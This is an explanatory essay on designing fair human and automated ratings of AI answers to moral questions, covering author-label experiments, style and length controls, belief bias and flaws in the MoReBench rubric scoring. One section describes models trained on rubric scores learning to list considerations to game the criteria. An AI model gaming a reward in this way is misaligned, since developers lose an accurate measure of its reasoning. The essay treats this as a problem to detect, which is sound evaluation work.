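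When a rater scores the same content differently after it is repeated or reworded, the change may reflect a considered judgment or a random click. A developer who discarded every changed rating as a non-attitude, meaning an answer with no real opinion behind it, would lose the considered judgments, while one who kept them all would also keep the random clicks.

These two wordings fail the test for equivalence because a checker can easily describe someone who thinks that creating a person is good but optional. A close paraphrase, such as replacing "create an extra happy person" with "bring one more happy person into existence", would probably pass but might reveal little, because neither version emphasizes a loss or an accusation. People will often dispute the equivalence of the wordings most likely to expose a framing effect.

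Reversing a comparison partly avoids this difficulty. The developer could ask some raters whether the world with the extra person is *better* than the world without them, and others whether the world without the person is *worse* than the world with them. On the ordinary meanings of "better" and "worse", the two questions must have the same answer. Defenders of Answer A say yes to both, and defenders of Answer B say no to both. The second wording emphasizes a loss without implying that anyone has failed, so it can still expose a framing effect, though not the one that "bad to fail" might cause.

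## Label-swap experiments: hiding the source and the persuasive cues

In a label-swap experiment, researchers show the same answer to different people under different author labels. Changing the label leaves the answer's text unchanged, whereas rewording a question may change its meaning. If researchers assign the labels at random, any difference in the average rating beyond chance comes from the label.

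A source label is sometimes useful. A reader who can't check a medical claim, for example, has good reason to trust a doctor more than a stranger. The label is much less useful to a rater judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because the rater can read both.

### The design in a literary experiment

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used thirty passages from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage. The researchers asked 556 people and 13 automated judges which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

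| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Automated judges choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the automated judges' by 34.3. As with answer order, averaging the correct and swapped conditions largely cancels the effect for people, who chose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time on average and 55.3% of the time without labels. A developer could therefore counterbalance the labels, but that means lying to half the raters, and leaving the labels out is simpler.

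The labels identified the passage's human author as Queneau, so his fame may explain part of the effect. Haverals and Martin got similar results with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested these only on automated judges.

### Labels and bad reasoning

The task in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) was closer to judging an argument than matching a literary style is. The 505 participants each rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Each person saw the same label on every comment, or no label. In reality, people had written all of the comments with help from AI.

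The fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labeled "AI" and 2.59 when labeled "AI with human assistance". They scored 3.35 when labeled "human" and 3.37 when labeled "human with AI assistance". The sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label but about 0.5 under a human label.

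The label weakened raters' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, which is the most worrying result for a developer who wants raters to judge reasoning. A check that used only good answers would have missed this effect. It came from raters giving extra credit to human authors rather than penalizing AI, since scores with the AI label were close to scores with no label.

People who saw one of the two human-led labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes rather than 28, and were just as confident. They may have read less critically. The experiment is limited because the comments were short, fallacies were probably more common than in ordinary discussion, and even expert annotators often disagree about which comments in this collection are fallacious.

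An eye-tracking experiment supports the idea that people read less critically under a human label. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people answers to health questions written by professionals or GPT-4o, and labeled each answer "human" or "AI" regardless of who wrote it. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. People looked at the human label more often than the AI label, and looked at the answer itself more often when it was labeled "AI".

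The label changed scores by 0.13 points, less than the real author did. GPT-4o's answers scored 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62, regardless of label. Sun and colleagues could measure both effects because they varied the author and the label separately. With only correct labels, the two effects would have partly canceled out.

### Moral advice with and without a name

Moral questions are closer to the question about the extra happy person. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. GPT-4 wrote its own advice after seeing one example of Appiah's writing, which kept the styles similar.

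The main experiment had 642 participants. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without the sources and found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would want, while the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups can be compared directly, and hiding the source shifted the result between them by 6.9 points, from a narrow win for Appiah to a narrow win for GPT-4.

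In an earlier blind test, Meincke and colleagues also asked 11 academics and clergy who specialize in ethics to choose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. These ethicists picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the result doesn't show which advice ethicists prefer. Meincke and colleagues did not test whether a label would influence the ethicists.

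### Guessing the author

Raters can still guess who wrote an answer when its source is hidden. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026; one author works at Google DeepMind) separates three things: who wrote an answer, who the reader thought wrote it, and whether the reader agreed with it. The researchers collected verdicts and short justifications on 60 scenarios, including trolley cases, from 30 people and two older OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family. New participants then guessed the author of each answer, earning a small payment for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification.

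Raters guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They thought an answer was more likely to come from a machine if it was longer, had no typos or avoided the first person.

In scenarios where a person has to do harm directly, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of the models. But they agreed less with answers they guessed an AI had written, and often agreed with AI answers that they thought a person had written.

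The second finding doesn't prove that the guess changed the rating, because Garcia and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. People who dislike an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it. The experiments with random labels are better evidence that beliefs about authorship can change ratings.

A simple calculation shows how much bias could survive blinding. Suppose that believing an answer is human raises its score by L, and that raters identify both human and AI answers correctly with probability p. Human answers then get the extra credit a share p of the time, and AI answers get it a share 1 − p of the time. The human answers keep an average advantage of

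pL − (1 − p)L = (2p − 1)L.

If a guess has as much influence as a printed label, 28% of the label effect remains at 64% accuracy and 42% at 71%. A guess probably has less influence, because a guesser is less sure, and raters who aren't paid to guess may not think about authorship at all. But a rater who uses chatbots every day might recognize a model's style more easily than these participants did.

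Developers usually compare two AI answers, so their raters are more likely to guess which model wrote each one. A developer can check for this by asking raters to guess after they finish rating. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants first judged pairs of moral explanations, assuming that people had written them all. They then learned that some came from a machine and tried to identify them. If guesses are no better than chance, the blinding has probably worked. If they are much better, the developer should check whether the ratings follow the guesses, although the ratings may have influenced the guesses.

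### When labels make no difference

Some experiments have found little or no label effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The message had a label crediting an expert AI model, a label crediting a human policy expert, or no label. The messages shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The shift was about 1 point larger under the human label than under the AI label (95% confidence interval from 0.8 points in favor of the AI label to 2.9 in favor of the human one). Judgments of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly either. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief in the labels can't explain these results.

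This result may differ from the others because both labels claimed expertise, which may have mattered more than whether the expert was human. Another possible reason is that the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. In the fallacy experiment, labels made little difference to sound comments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in research by Ji and Zhang, where an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive but strong arguments partly made up for it.

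People can also be persuaded by an author they trust less. In Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas changed their minds just as much. *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice* (2023) found that people rated an author as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but didn't rate its advice lower. However, *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) found that people rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective and of lower quality when they knew ChatGPT wrote it.

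A developer should hide each answer's author anyway, because the label can do harm in at least some tasks. But hiding it will not protect raters from an answer that is persuasive in itself.

### Labels and automated judges

Automated judges can be more sensitive to labels than people, as in the literary experiment, or less sensitive, as in the fallacy experiment, where the three models gave similar scores under every label.

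The content of the label matters too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of ingredients for a story. Calling a set "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models agreed less with political and social statements when the label attributed them to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop in agreement.

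A single overall choice may be easier to sway than separate scores. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, swapped the names of three models on 30 blog posts. Votes for the best post moved by up to 50 percentage points, while scores for qualities such as coherence moved by no more than 12. The sample was small, but the result gives some reason to collect separate scores even when the judge is a machine.

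### How much style matters

Two answers can still differ in length, layout and tone when their sources are hidden. These cues don't always have a large effect. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a persuasive cue by changing it and keeping the content the same, as they do with labels. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Four of five automated judges preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs preferred it 57% of the time on average, which is not clearly different from an even split. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025),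 automated judges preferred the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Developers therefore have more reason to control style when they use automated judges than when they use people, at least for these two cues.

### Length caps

The simplest way to control length is to set a limit, and the best recent test of this comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. In most of the experiments, the persuader argued for a political position, such as a change in UK policy, and people rated their agreement before and after the chat.

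The AI moved people's opinions 4.1 percentage points further than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practiced against it and studied what it would have written in their place. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 59 words and took nearly two minutes. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

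The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from length alone. The cap also removed more than padding, as the average number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. In a philosophical answer, a cap could remove the reply to the strongest objection. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a limit that leaves room for a complete argument and having the AI write to that limit, instead of shortening finished answers.

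Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models kept writing more than the requested length and others less, so they corrected the target every day. If the goal is an average of 50 words and the first half of the messages averaged 60, the target for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words. This method matches the average length, but one message can still be twice as long as another. For pairwise ratings, the two answers in each pair need to be about equally long, so the developer has to check every pair.

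### Rewriting answers in one style

An editor or an AI can also rewrite both answers in the same plain style. This should remove many cues at once and make the author harder to guess.

Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite one model's moral justifications to be shorter and include typos, like the human-written ones. Participants became worse at spotting the AI, although they still did better than chance. They continued to agree less with answers they attributed to an AI, but the AI's answers no longer had an advantage in the hardest moral scenarios. That advantage may have come from polish, or the rewriting may have removed some of the reasoning, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

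Tests on automated judges also show partial success at best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in another style reduced one small Llama model's measured bias towards its own answers from 18.7% to 7.2%. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. This made the judges favor their own answers more. The paper attributes this to judges favoring the answer they agree with once the styles match. If people do the same, removing stylistic differences could give a rater's prior opinion more influence over the choice.

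None of these experiments had people compare two philosophical essays before and after a neutral rewrite, so the benefit for that task is unknown. A rewrite could also change the argument. In Answer B about the extra happy person, an outcome can be better *only if* it is better for someone. An editor simplifying the prose might write that an outcome is better *if* it is better for someone. This sounds almost the same, but Answer B's conclusion no longer follows from it. An AI editor might make the opposite mistake and add a premise that the author forgot, which would improve the weaker answer.

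A developer who rewrites answers should have someone list the premises and conclusion of both versions without knowing which is the original. If the lists differ, the rewrite has changed the argument. The developer can also collect some ratings of the original answers to see whether the rewriting changes which answer wins.

### Removing confident language

Hackenburg and colleagues found that words such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly", which could make an argument look stronger than it is, did not explain the AI's success. The AI used fewer such emphatic words than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Its advantage remained intact after they adjusted for both.

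This was a statistical adjustment, and nobody in the experiment read a version with the confident words removed. It is evidence that confident wording wasn't the main source of the AI's persuasiveness, but it doesn't show that removing those words would have no effect on ratings.

Deleting expressions of confidence can also remove useful information. Suppose Answer A says that creating the extra happy person is certainly better, and Answer B says that it is probably not. Specialists disagree on this question, so Answer B describes the state of the debate more accurately, and a rater should be able to give it credit. Removing "certainly" and "probably" would make the two answers look equally careful. Some qualifications also limit what an answer claims. Deleting "other things equal" from Answer A would extend its claim to every happy child, including one whose birth harms someone else.

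One compromise is to remove words that only add emphasis and to state each answer's confidence once, in a standard format. Raters could then judge whether that confidence is justified.

### Adjusting for style afterwards

A developer can also leave the answers alone and correct for style when analyzing the ratings. For length, this means adding a term to the usual formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁ + g(L₂ − L₁))).

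Here L is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and g is the advantage of each extra hundred words. The developer estimates g and the scores R together from the ratings. If g is 0.2 and Answer A is 200 words longer than Answer B, length adds 0.4 to A's lead. With that advantage, A would win about 60% of comparisons if the answers were otherwise equal.

This method doesn't damage any arguments, and the developer can undo it later. But it treats everything correlated with length as bias. If Answer A is longer because it deals with an objection that Answer B ignores, the adjustment takes away credit that A deserves. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes this problem in earlier work by Li and others on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous AI answers. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking of the models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether style was a bias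 or a real sign of quality.

Style features also overlap. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it's hard to tell which of these features raters respond to. *What Wins a Vote?* estimated their effects together, using votes from a French government website. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. Even a stable link may not be a bias, since a varied vocabulary might come with more precise thinking. In *compar:IA* (2026), the website's developers say the influence of style is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

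For philosophical answers, a developer should report results with and without the style adjustment. If the same answer wins both times, the measured style features probably didn't decide the result. If the winner changes, someone has to read the answers to find out what the extra words were for.

### The force of the argument

A developer can delete a professor's name and limit both answers to 400 words, but cannot hide the argument, because the rater has to judge it. A strong argument should persuade a rater, but an argument can be forceful and still be wrong.

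In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI with limits on length and speed was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions 9.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. A large effect therefore remained even when messages were short and participants didn't know who they were talking to. Appiah similarly suspected that GPT-4 succeeded in the advice experiment because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. Blinded raters would also like an answer close to what most people already believe.

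People seemed to be persuaded by the number of claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

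Philosophical answers contain fewer facts to check, but the same thing could happen with reasons. An answer that lists eight considerations in favor of creating the extra happy person might beat one that raises a single decisive objection. Scoring the justification apart from the verdict may help a rater notice this. Otherwise, training on the ratings could reward piling up reasons.

Waiting might also weaken the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who rate an answer immediately after reading it may therefore be judging its argument when it is most persuasive. A developer could ask for a second rating some weeks later, but a changed rating would be hard to interpret because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

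## Rubrics that score reasoning apart from the conclusion

Raters still see an answer's conclusion even when its author is hidden and its style is controlled. People judge an argument more favorably when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard measured it in 1983 with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They asked people to assume the premises were true and judge whether each conclusion followed.

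One valid argument had a conclusion that few people believe: no nutritional things are inexpensive, some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. One invalid argument had a conclusion that everyone believes: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. (The premises leave open that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette.) This is how often people accepted each kind of argument:

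| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 46 points when they disbelieved the conclusion, but by only 18 points when they believed it. Believing the conclusion seems to make people check the argument less, much as a human-author label did with fallacious comments.

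A separate score for reasoning is meant to let a rater record that an argument is good even though its conclusion is wrong. But the instructions in this experiment asked people only whether the conclusion followed, and their beliefs still influenced their answers. As well as scoring reasoning separately, a rubric therefore has to divide that judgment into points that a rater can check against the text.

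### How MoReBench scores moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning separately from the conclusion on 1,000 moral dilemmas, each ending in a choice between two actions. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has a last chance this season to collect medical data, but a climber is showing early signs of altitude sickness. The choice is whether the team should push on or turn back.

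The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write a rubric for each dilemma. The rubrics have 20 to 49 criteria each and 23,018 in total, in five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the response should do | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Name the relevant moral considerations and assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | Explain how the considerations weigh against each other and lead to the conclusion | 24.2% |
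| Helpful outcome | Make the options and their consequences clear | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Reason systematically and support its claims | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The Himalayan rubric gives +3 for stating any clear conclusion and −3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind. A second expert reviewed every rubric, with instructions to remove criteria that assume a claim many moral philosophers reject.

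The instructions still allow a criterion to require a particular answer, mainly when the AI has to act rather than advise, or when all reasonable arguments point the same way. A developer should leave out such criteria for a disputed question like the one about the extra happy person.

To test whether graders can apply the rubrics consistently, two experts independently marked which criteria AI responses met for a sample of 100 dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means they agree 87.5% of the time. This is good agreement on whether a response makes a certain point, but it isn't evidence that a good response needs to make that point.

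An automated judge, GPT-oss-120b, did the rest of the grading. It was almost as accurate as the best judge the researchers tried, at about an eightieth of the cost. AI models met over 80% of the criteria for harmless outcomes but fewer than half of those for logical process, according to *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), an account of the results written for Scale AI, the data company that helped build the benchmark. The main results come from the models' thinking traces, the text they produce before a final answer. Raters often don't see these traces.

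### An apparent error in the scoring formula

Chiu and colleagues print the score for a response as

score = Σ sgn(p) · r · p / Σ |p|,

where p is a criterion's weight, sgn(p) is the weight's sign (+1 or −1), and r is +1 if the response fulfills the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying a weight by its own sign always gives a positive number, so the formula treats a fault as if it were a merit. Here are two responses to the Himalayan dilemma, scored on three of its criteria:

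| Criterion | Weight | Careful response | Reckless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers the risk to grant funding | +2 | No | No |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind | −3 | No | Yes |

Under the printed formula, the careful response scores (3 − 2 − 3) / 8 = −0.25 and the reckless one scores (3 − 2 + 3) / 8 = 0.5, so leaving Alex behind raises the score.

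The paper's text describes a different rule, in which fulfilling a negative criterion should lower the score and scores run from 0 to 100. An appendix adds that the rule should distinguish a response that does nothing right from one that also does something wrong, which the formula of HealthBench, an earlier medical benchmark, did not always do. These descriptions fit a rule in which a response earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight for fulfilling a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one. The careful response then earns (3 + 3) / 8, or 75 out of 100, and the reckless one earns 3 / 8, or 37.5. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which reused the benchmark, describes its scoring this way, so the error is probably in the printed formula rather than the published scores.

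Even under the corrected rule, a blank answer would earn credit for avoiding every negative criterion. Based on how often each weight occurs, it would score about 10 out of 100 across the benchmark.

Long responses also have more chances to meet criteria. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by its average response length in characters. A model that averages 2,000 characters loses half its score. This is too harsh for philosophy, because a 500-word essay has roughly 3,000 characters and would keep only a third of its score, however good its arguments. Setting the same length limit for every answer in advance is fairer.

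### Strong essays for opposite conclusions

A rubric that scores only reasoning should give equally good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same score. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote an essay of about 500 words for each dilemma, defending a conclusion the researchers had assigned at random. Five other experts wrote equally careful essays for the opposite conclusion. The automated judge gave the two sets average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

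This is the right kind of test, and it needs no answer key. But with 30 essays in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −5 to +9 points out of 100, so one set could still have a moderate advantage.

A bigger problem is that the random assignment can hide bias in individual rubrics. Suppose each of the 30 rubrics favored one of the two conclusions by 20 points. The favored conclusion would be in the first set for about half of the dilemmas and in the second set for the rest, so most of the advantage would cancel. The two sets' averages would differ by more than about 7 points only one time in 20. The result therefore fits both fair rubrics and rubrics that each strongly favor one conclusion. Counterbalancing can hide a position lock in the same way.

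A developer could make the test more revealing by asking each rubric's author which conclusion they favor, then comparing the scores of essays that defend it with those of essays that oppose it. If the rubrics carry their authors' opinions, the favored essays will score higher, even when authors favor opposite conclusions and their biases would otherwise cancel out.

The researchers also checked that the rubrics distinguish good reasoning from bad. The first six experts wrote three versions of each essay, at the level of a middle schooler, a college student and a trained philosopher, and the scores differed significantly between levels. Their instructions for the weakest essays were to make quick decisions that ignored important considerations and the people affected, and for the best essays to cover all of them. Many of the criteria reward that coverage, so this is a fairly easy test. A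 polished essay with one invalid step would be a harder test, and closer to what a rater of AI answers faces.

The best essays, by philosophers trying to write a good answer, scored a surprisingly low 0.53. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is little more than half of the available credit, though it would correspond to about 77% if the researchers used the printed formula's range of −1 to 1. Perhaps 500 words were too few to cover more than 20 criteria, or perhaps many criteria require points that a good answer doesn't need.

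### Criteria that follow their author's argument

Zhu and Lazar found evidence for the second explanation. The benchmark's instructions require criteria that most good responses would meet, not points that belong to "only one line of argument". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the new versions. In total, 5,043 criteria (44%) changed.

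In one dilemma, a person hesitates to take medication that their therapist recommends. One of the original criteria required the response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, which a thoughtful response could easily leave out. The new criterion is whether the response addresses the significance of the therapist's recommendation as the person's condition worsens, while considering the reasons for hesitating.

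After the rewriting, the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Almost all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored 52 to 59 on the original versions of these criteria and 94 to 97 on the new ones.

The 44% figure depends on a strict judge. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 passed 52% of the human-written criteria, while Kimi K2.5 passed 70%. All three judge models failed the same 23.8% of the human-written criteria, compared with 5.8% of those written by AI models, so a quarter is a more cautious estimate. The judges may also be biased toward AI models' wording, so philosophers should repeat the check before anyone relies on the exact figure.

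The higher scores don't prove that the new rubrics are better. A vaguer criterion is easier to meet, and one that almost every response meets can't separate good answers from bad ones. Two of the smallest models in the study each met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria. Zhu and Lazar did not use the new rubrics to rescore the essays written at three levels of quality, which would have shown whether the rubrics can still distinguish a philosopher's essay from a middle schooler's.

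Some human-written criteria were hard to meet because they combined several requirements. One required a response to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was a "suitable and humane" home for a German shepherd. One response failed this criterion but met a model-written one that required only that it consider the dog's welfare and the suitability of dorm or campus life. Across 5,181 pairs of criteria that covered a similar point, responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%.

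Zhu and Lazar also asked AI models to write rubrics. Rubrics from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, weighted by importance. The researchers compared the rubrics for the 100 dilemmas where the human ones seemed to contain the most points missing from the models' rubrics. They counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the human one.

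These counts are a poor guide to which points matter most. Nearly half of the extra model points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write a celebratory article on a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations, one model's rubric included consulting an editor. Only the human rubric covered whether another journalist would write the article anyway and whether it was fair to punish the innocent band members, which are arguably the more philosophical questions. A developer could let a model draft a rubric, but should still have philosophers add what it missed.

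The main danger for a disputed question is that a rubric can favor its author's line of argument. An author who rejects Answer A to the question about the extra happy person might include the criterion "Considers whether the view favors a vast population of barely happy people." This is a serious objection to Answer A's principle that a world with more good in it is better, but it is hardly relevant to Answer B, which would lose points for leaving it out. A rater could apply this criterion honestly and still produce a biased score. A second reviewer helps only if they would notice the slant, so a developer should choose one who defends the opposite conclusion.

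### The order of options and criteria

Rubrics can cause order effects even when a rater sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six automated judges with rubrics that described each score from 1 to 5. They rotated the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that scored the moral dilemmas, showed almost no preference.

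The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria together, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, first using scores collected with the score options in a fixed order, then using scores averaged over ten balanced orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Rankings can be unstable even when a judge has no overall preference for a position: GPT-OSS-120B's top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

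Telling the judges to ignore the order made no difference. Adding worked examples of responses at both ends of the scale reduced the position effect by about a third. Averaging over several orders worked better, and random orders were about as good as balanced ones. Averaging over five orders improved agreement with human ratings 87% as much as averaging over ten, but only judges with a strong position effect improved much.

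Xu and colleagues did not test people. Earlier marks could still influence a person working down a list of criteria, who might, for example, find one bad mistake and then judge every later criterion more strictly. Developers can shuffle the criteria for each rater at no extra cost. They can also have different raters score different criteria, though each would still have to read the whole answer.

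### When training rewards ticking boxes

Developers also use rubric scores to train AI models, which encourages the models to meet the criteria in the easiest way. A model can name a consideration in one sentence but may need a page to explain how it bears on the conclusion. In the moral dilemmas, a response could fail every criterion for logical process and still meet about three-quarters of all the criteria.

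In the rubric-writing experiment, Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote lists of criteria that captured 85.7% of the human rubrics' content, but its moral analyses scored only 54.1 on the same rubrics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judge answered a slightly different question in each case and a list of criteria can cover both sides of every issue. Even so, a model under pressure to raise its score might learn that a list of considerations scores higher than an argument. Zhu and Lazar note that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

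A weighted sum makes this worse, because a long list of minor merits can outweigh a broken argument. A developer can instead give an answer no credit for the considerations it names unless its conclusion follows from its premises. Negative weights for irrelevant considerations would penalize padding. Reserving some criteria for testing also helps. If scores rise on the training criteria but not on the reserved ones, the model is probably learning to satisfy the rubric rather than to reason.

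No list of criteria can anticipate every good argument, however. An answer may earn nothing for an objection that the rubric's author never thought of. Developers should therefore ask some experts to compare answers without seeing the rubric, and investigate when the experts' choices disagree with the rubric scores.

### A rubric for the extra happy person

Here is a short rubric for the running example, with both answers scored as written. Answer A's "yes" is based on the principle that a world with more good in it is better, while Answer B's "no" is based on the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

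| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear answer, or explains why none is justified | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| States the general principle behind its answer | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows from the stated premises, without the reader adding one | +3 | Yes | No |
| Supports the principle with a reason that an opponent could accept | +2 | No | No |
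| States a serious objection to the principle and replies to it | +3 | No | No |
| Treats "better" as "required", or "not better" as "bad" | −2 | No | No |

The weights add up to 15, ignoring signs. Answer A earns 2 + 3 + 3 for the criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding the confusion in the last row, which makes 10 out of 15, or 67%. Answer B earns 7 out of 15, or 47%.

The scores differ because Answer B is missing a step. Answer B relies on the fact that never existing is not worse for the person who never exists, but this doesn't imply that existing is not better for the person who does exist. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a life can be better for someone only if not having it would have been worse for them. With that premise added, both answers score 67%.

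A rater's own opinion can still bias this judgment. Someone who already agrees with Answer B may supply the missing premise without noticing and mark "Yes", while someone who disagrees will see the gap at once. The words "without the reader adding one" are meant to make both raters apply the same standard. Raters could also write out the premises and the conclusion before marking the criterion, so a developer can see whether they added anything.

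The rubric also has a weakness that favors Answer A, which passes the third criterion easily because its principle is so strong that it almost contains the conclusion. Defenders of Answer B reject that principle, and Answer A contains no reason for them to accept it. The fourth criterion is meant to address this, but it has a lower weight than the third, and a developer could reasonably swap the weights.

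The criterion about objections doesn't name one, so it can apply equally to both answers. Raters may still need examples of what counts, and the guidance should include one for each answer, because a rater who knows only one of the objections will tend to find fault with only one of the answers. For Answer A, the example could be the vast population of barely happy people. For Answer B, a serious objection is that if existence can't be better for a person, it seems that it can't be worse either, which would make it hard to explain what is bad about creating someone who will only suffer.

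Before using the rubric, the developer should have a defender of each position write the strongest answer they can. If raters consistently score one answer higher, someone should examine the criteria responsible, because the scores alone can't show whether a criterion is slanted or one argument is better.

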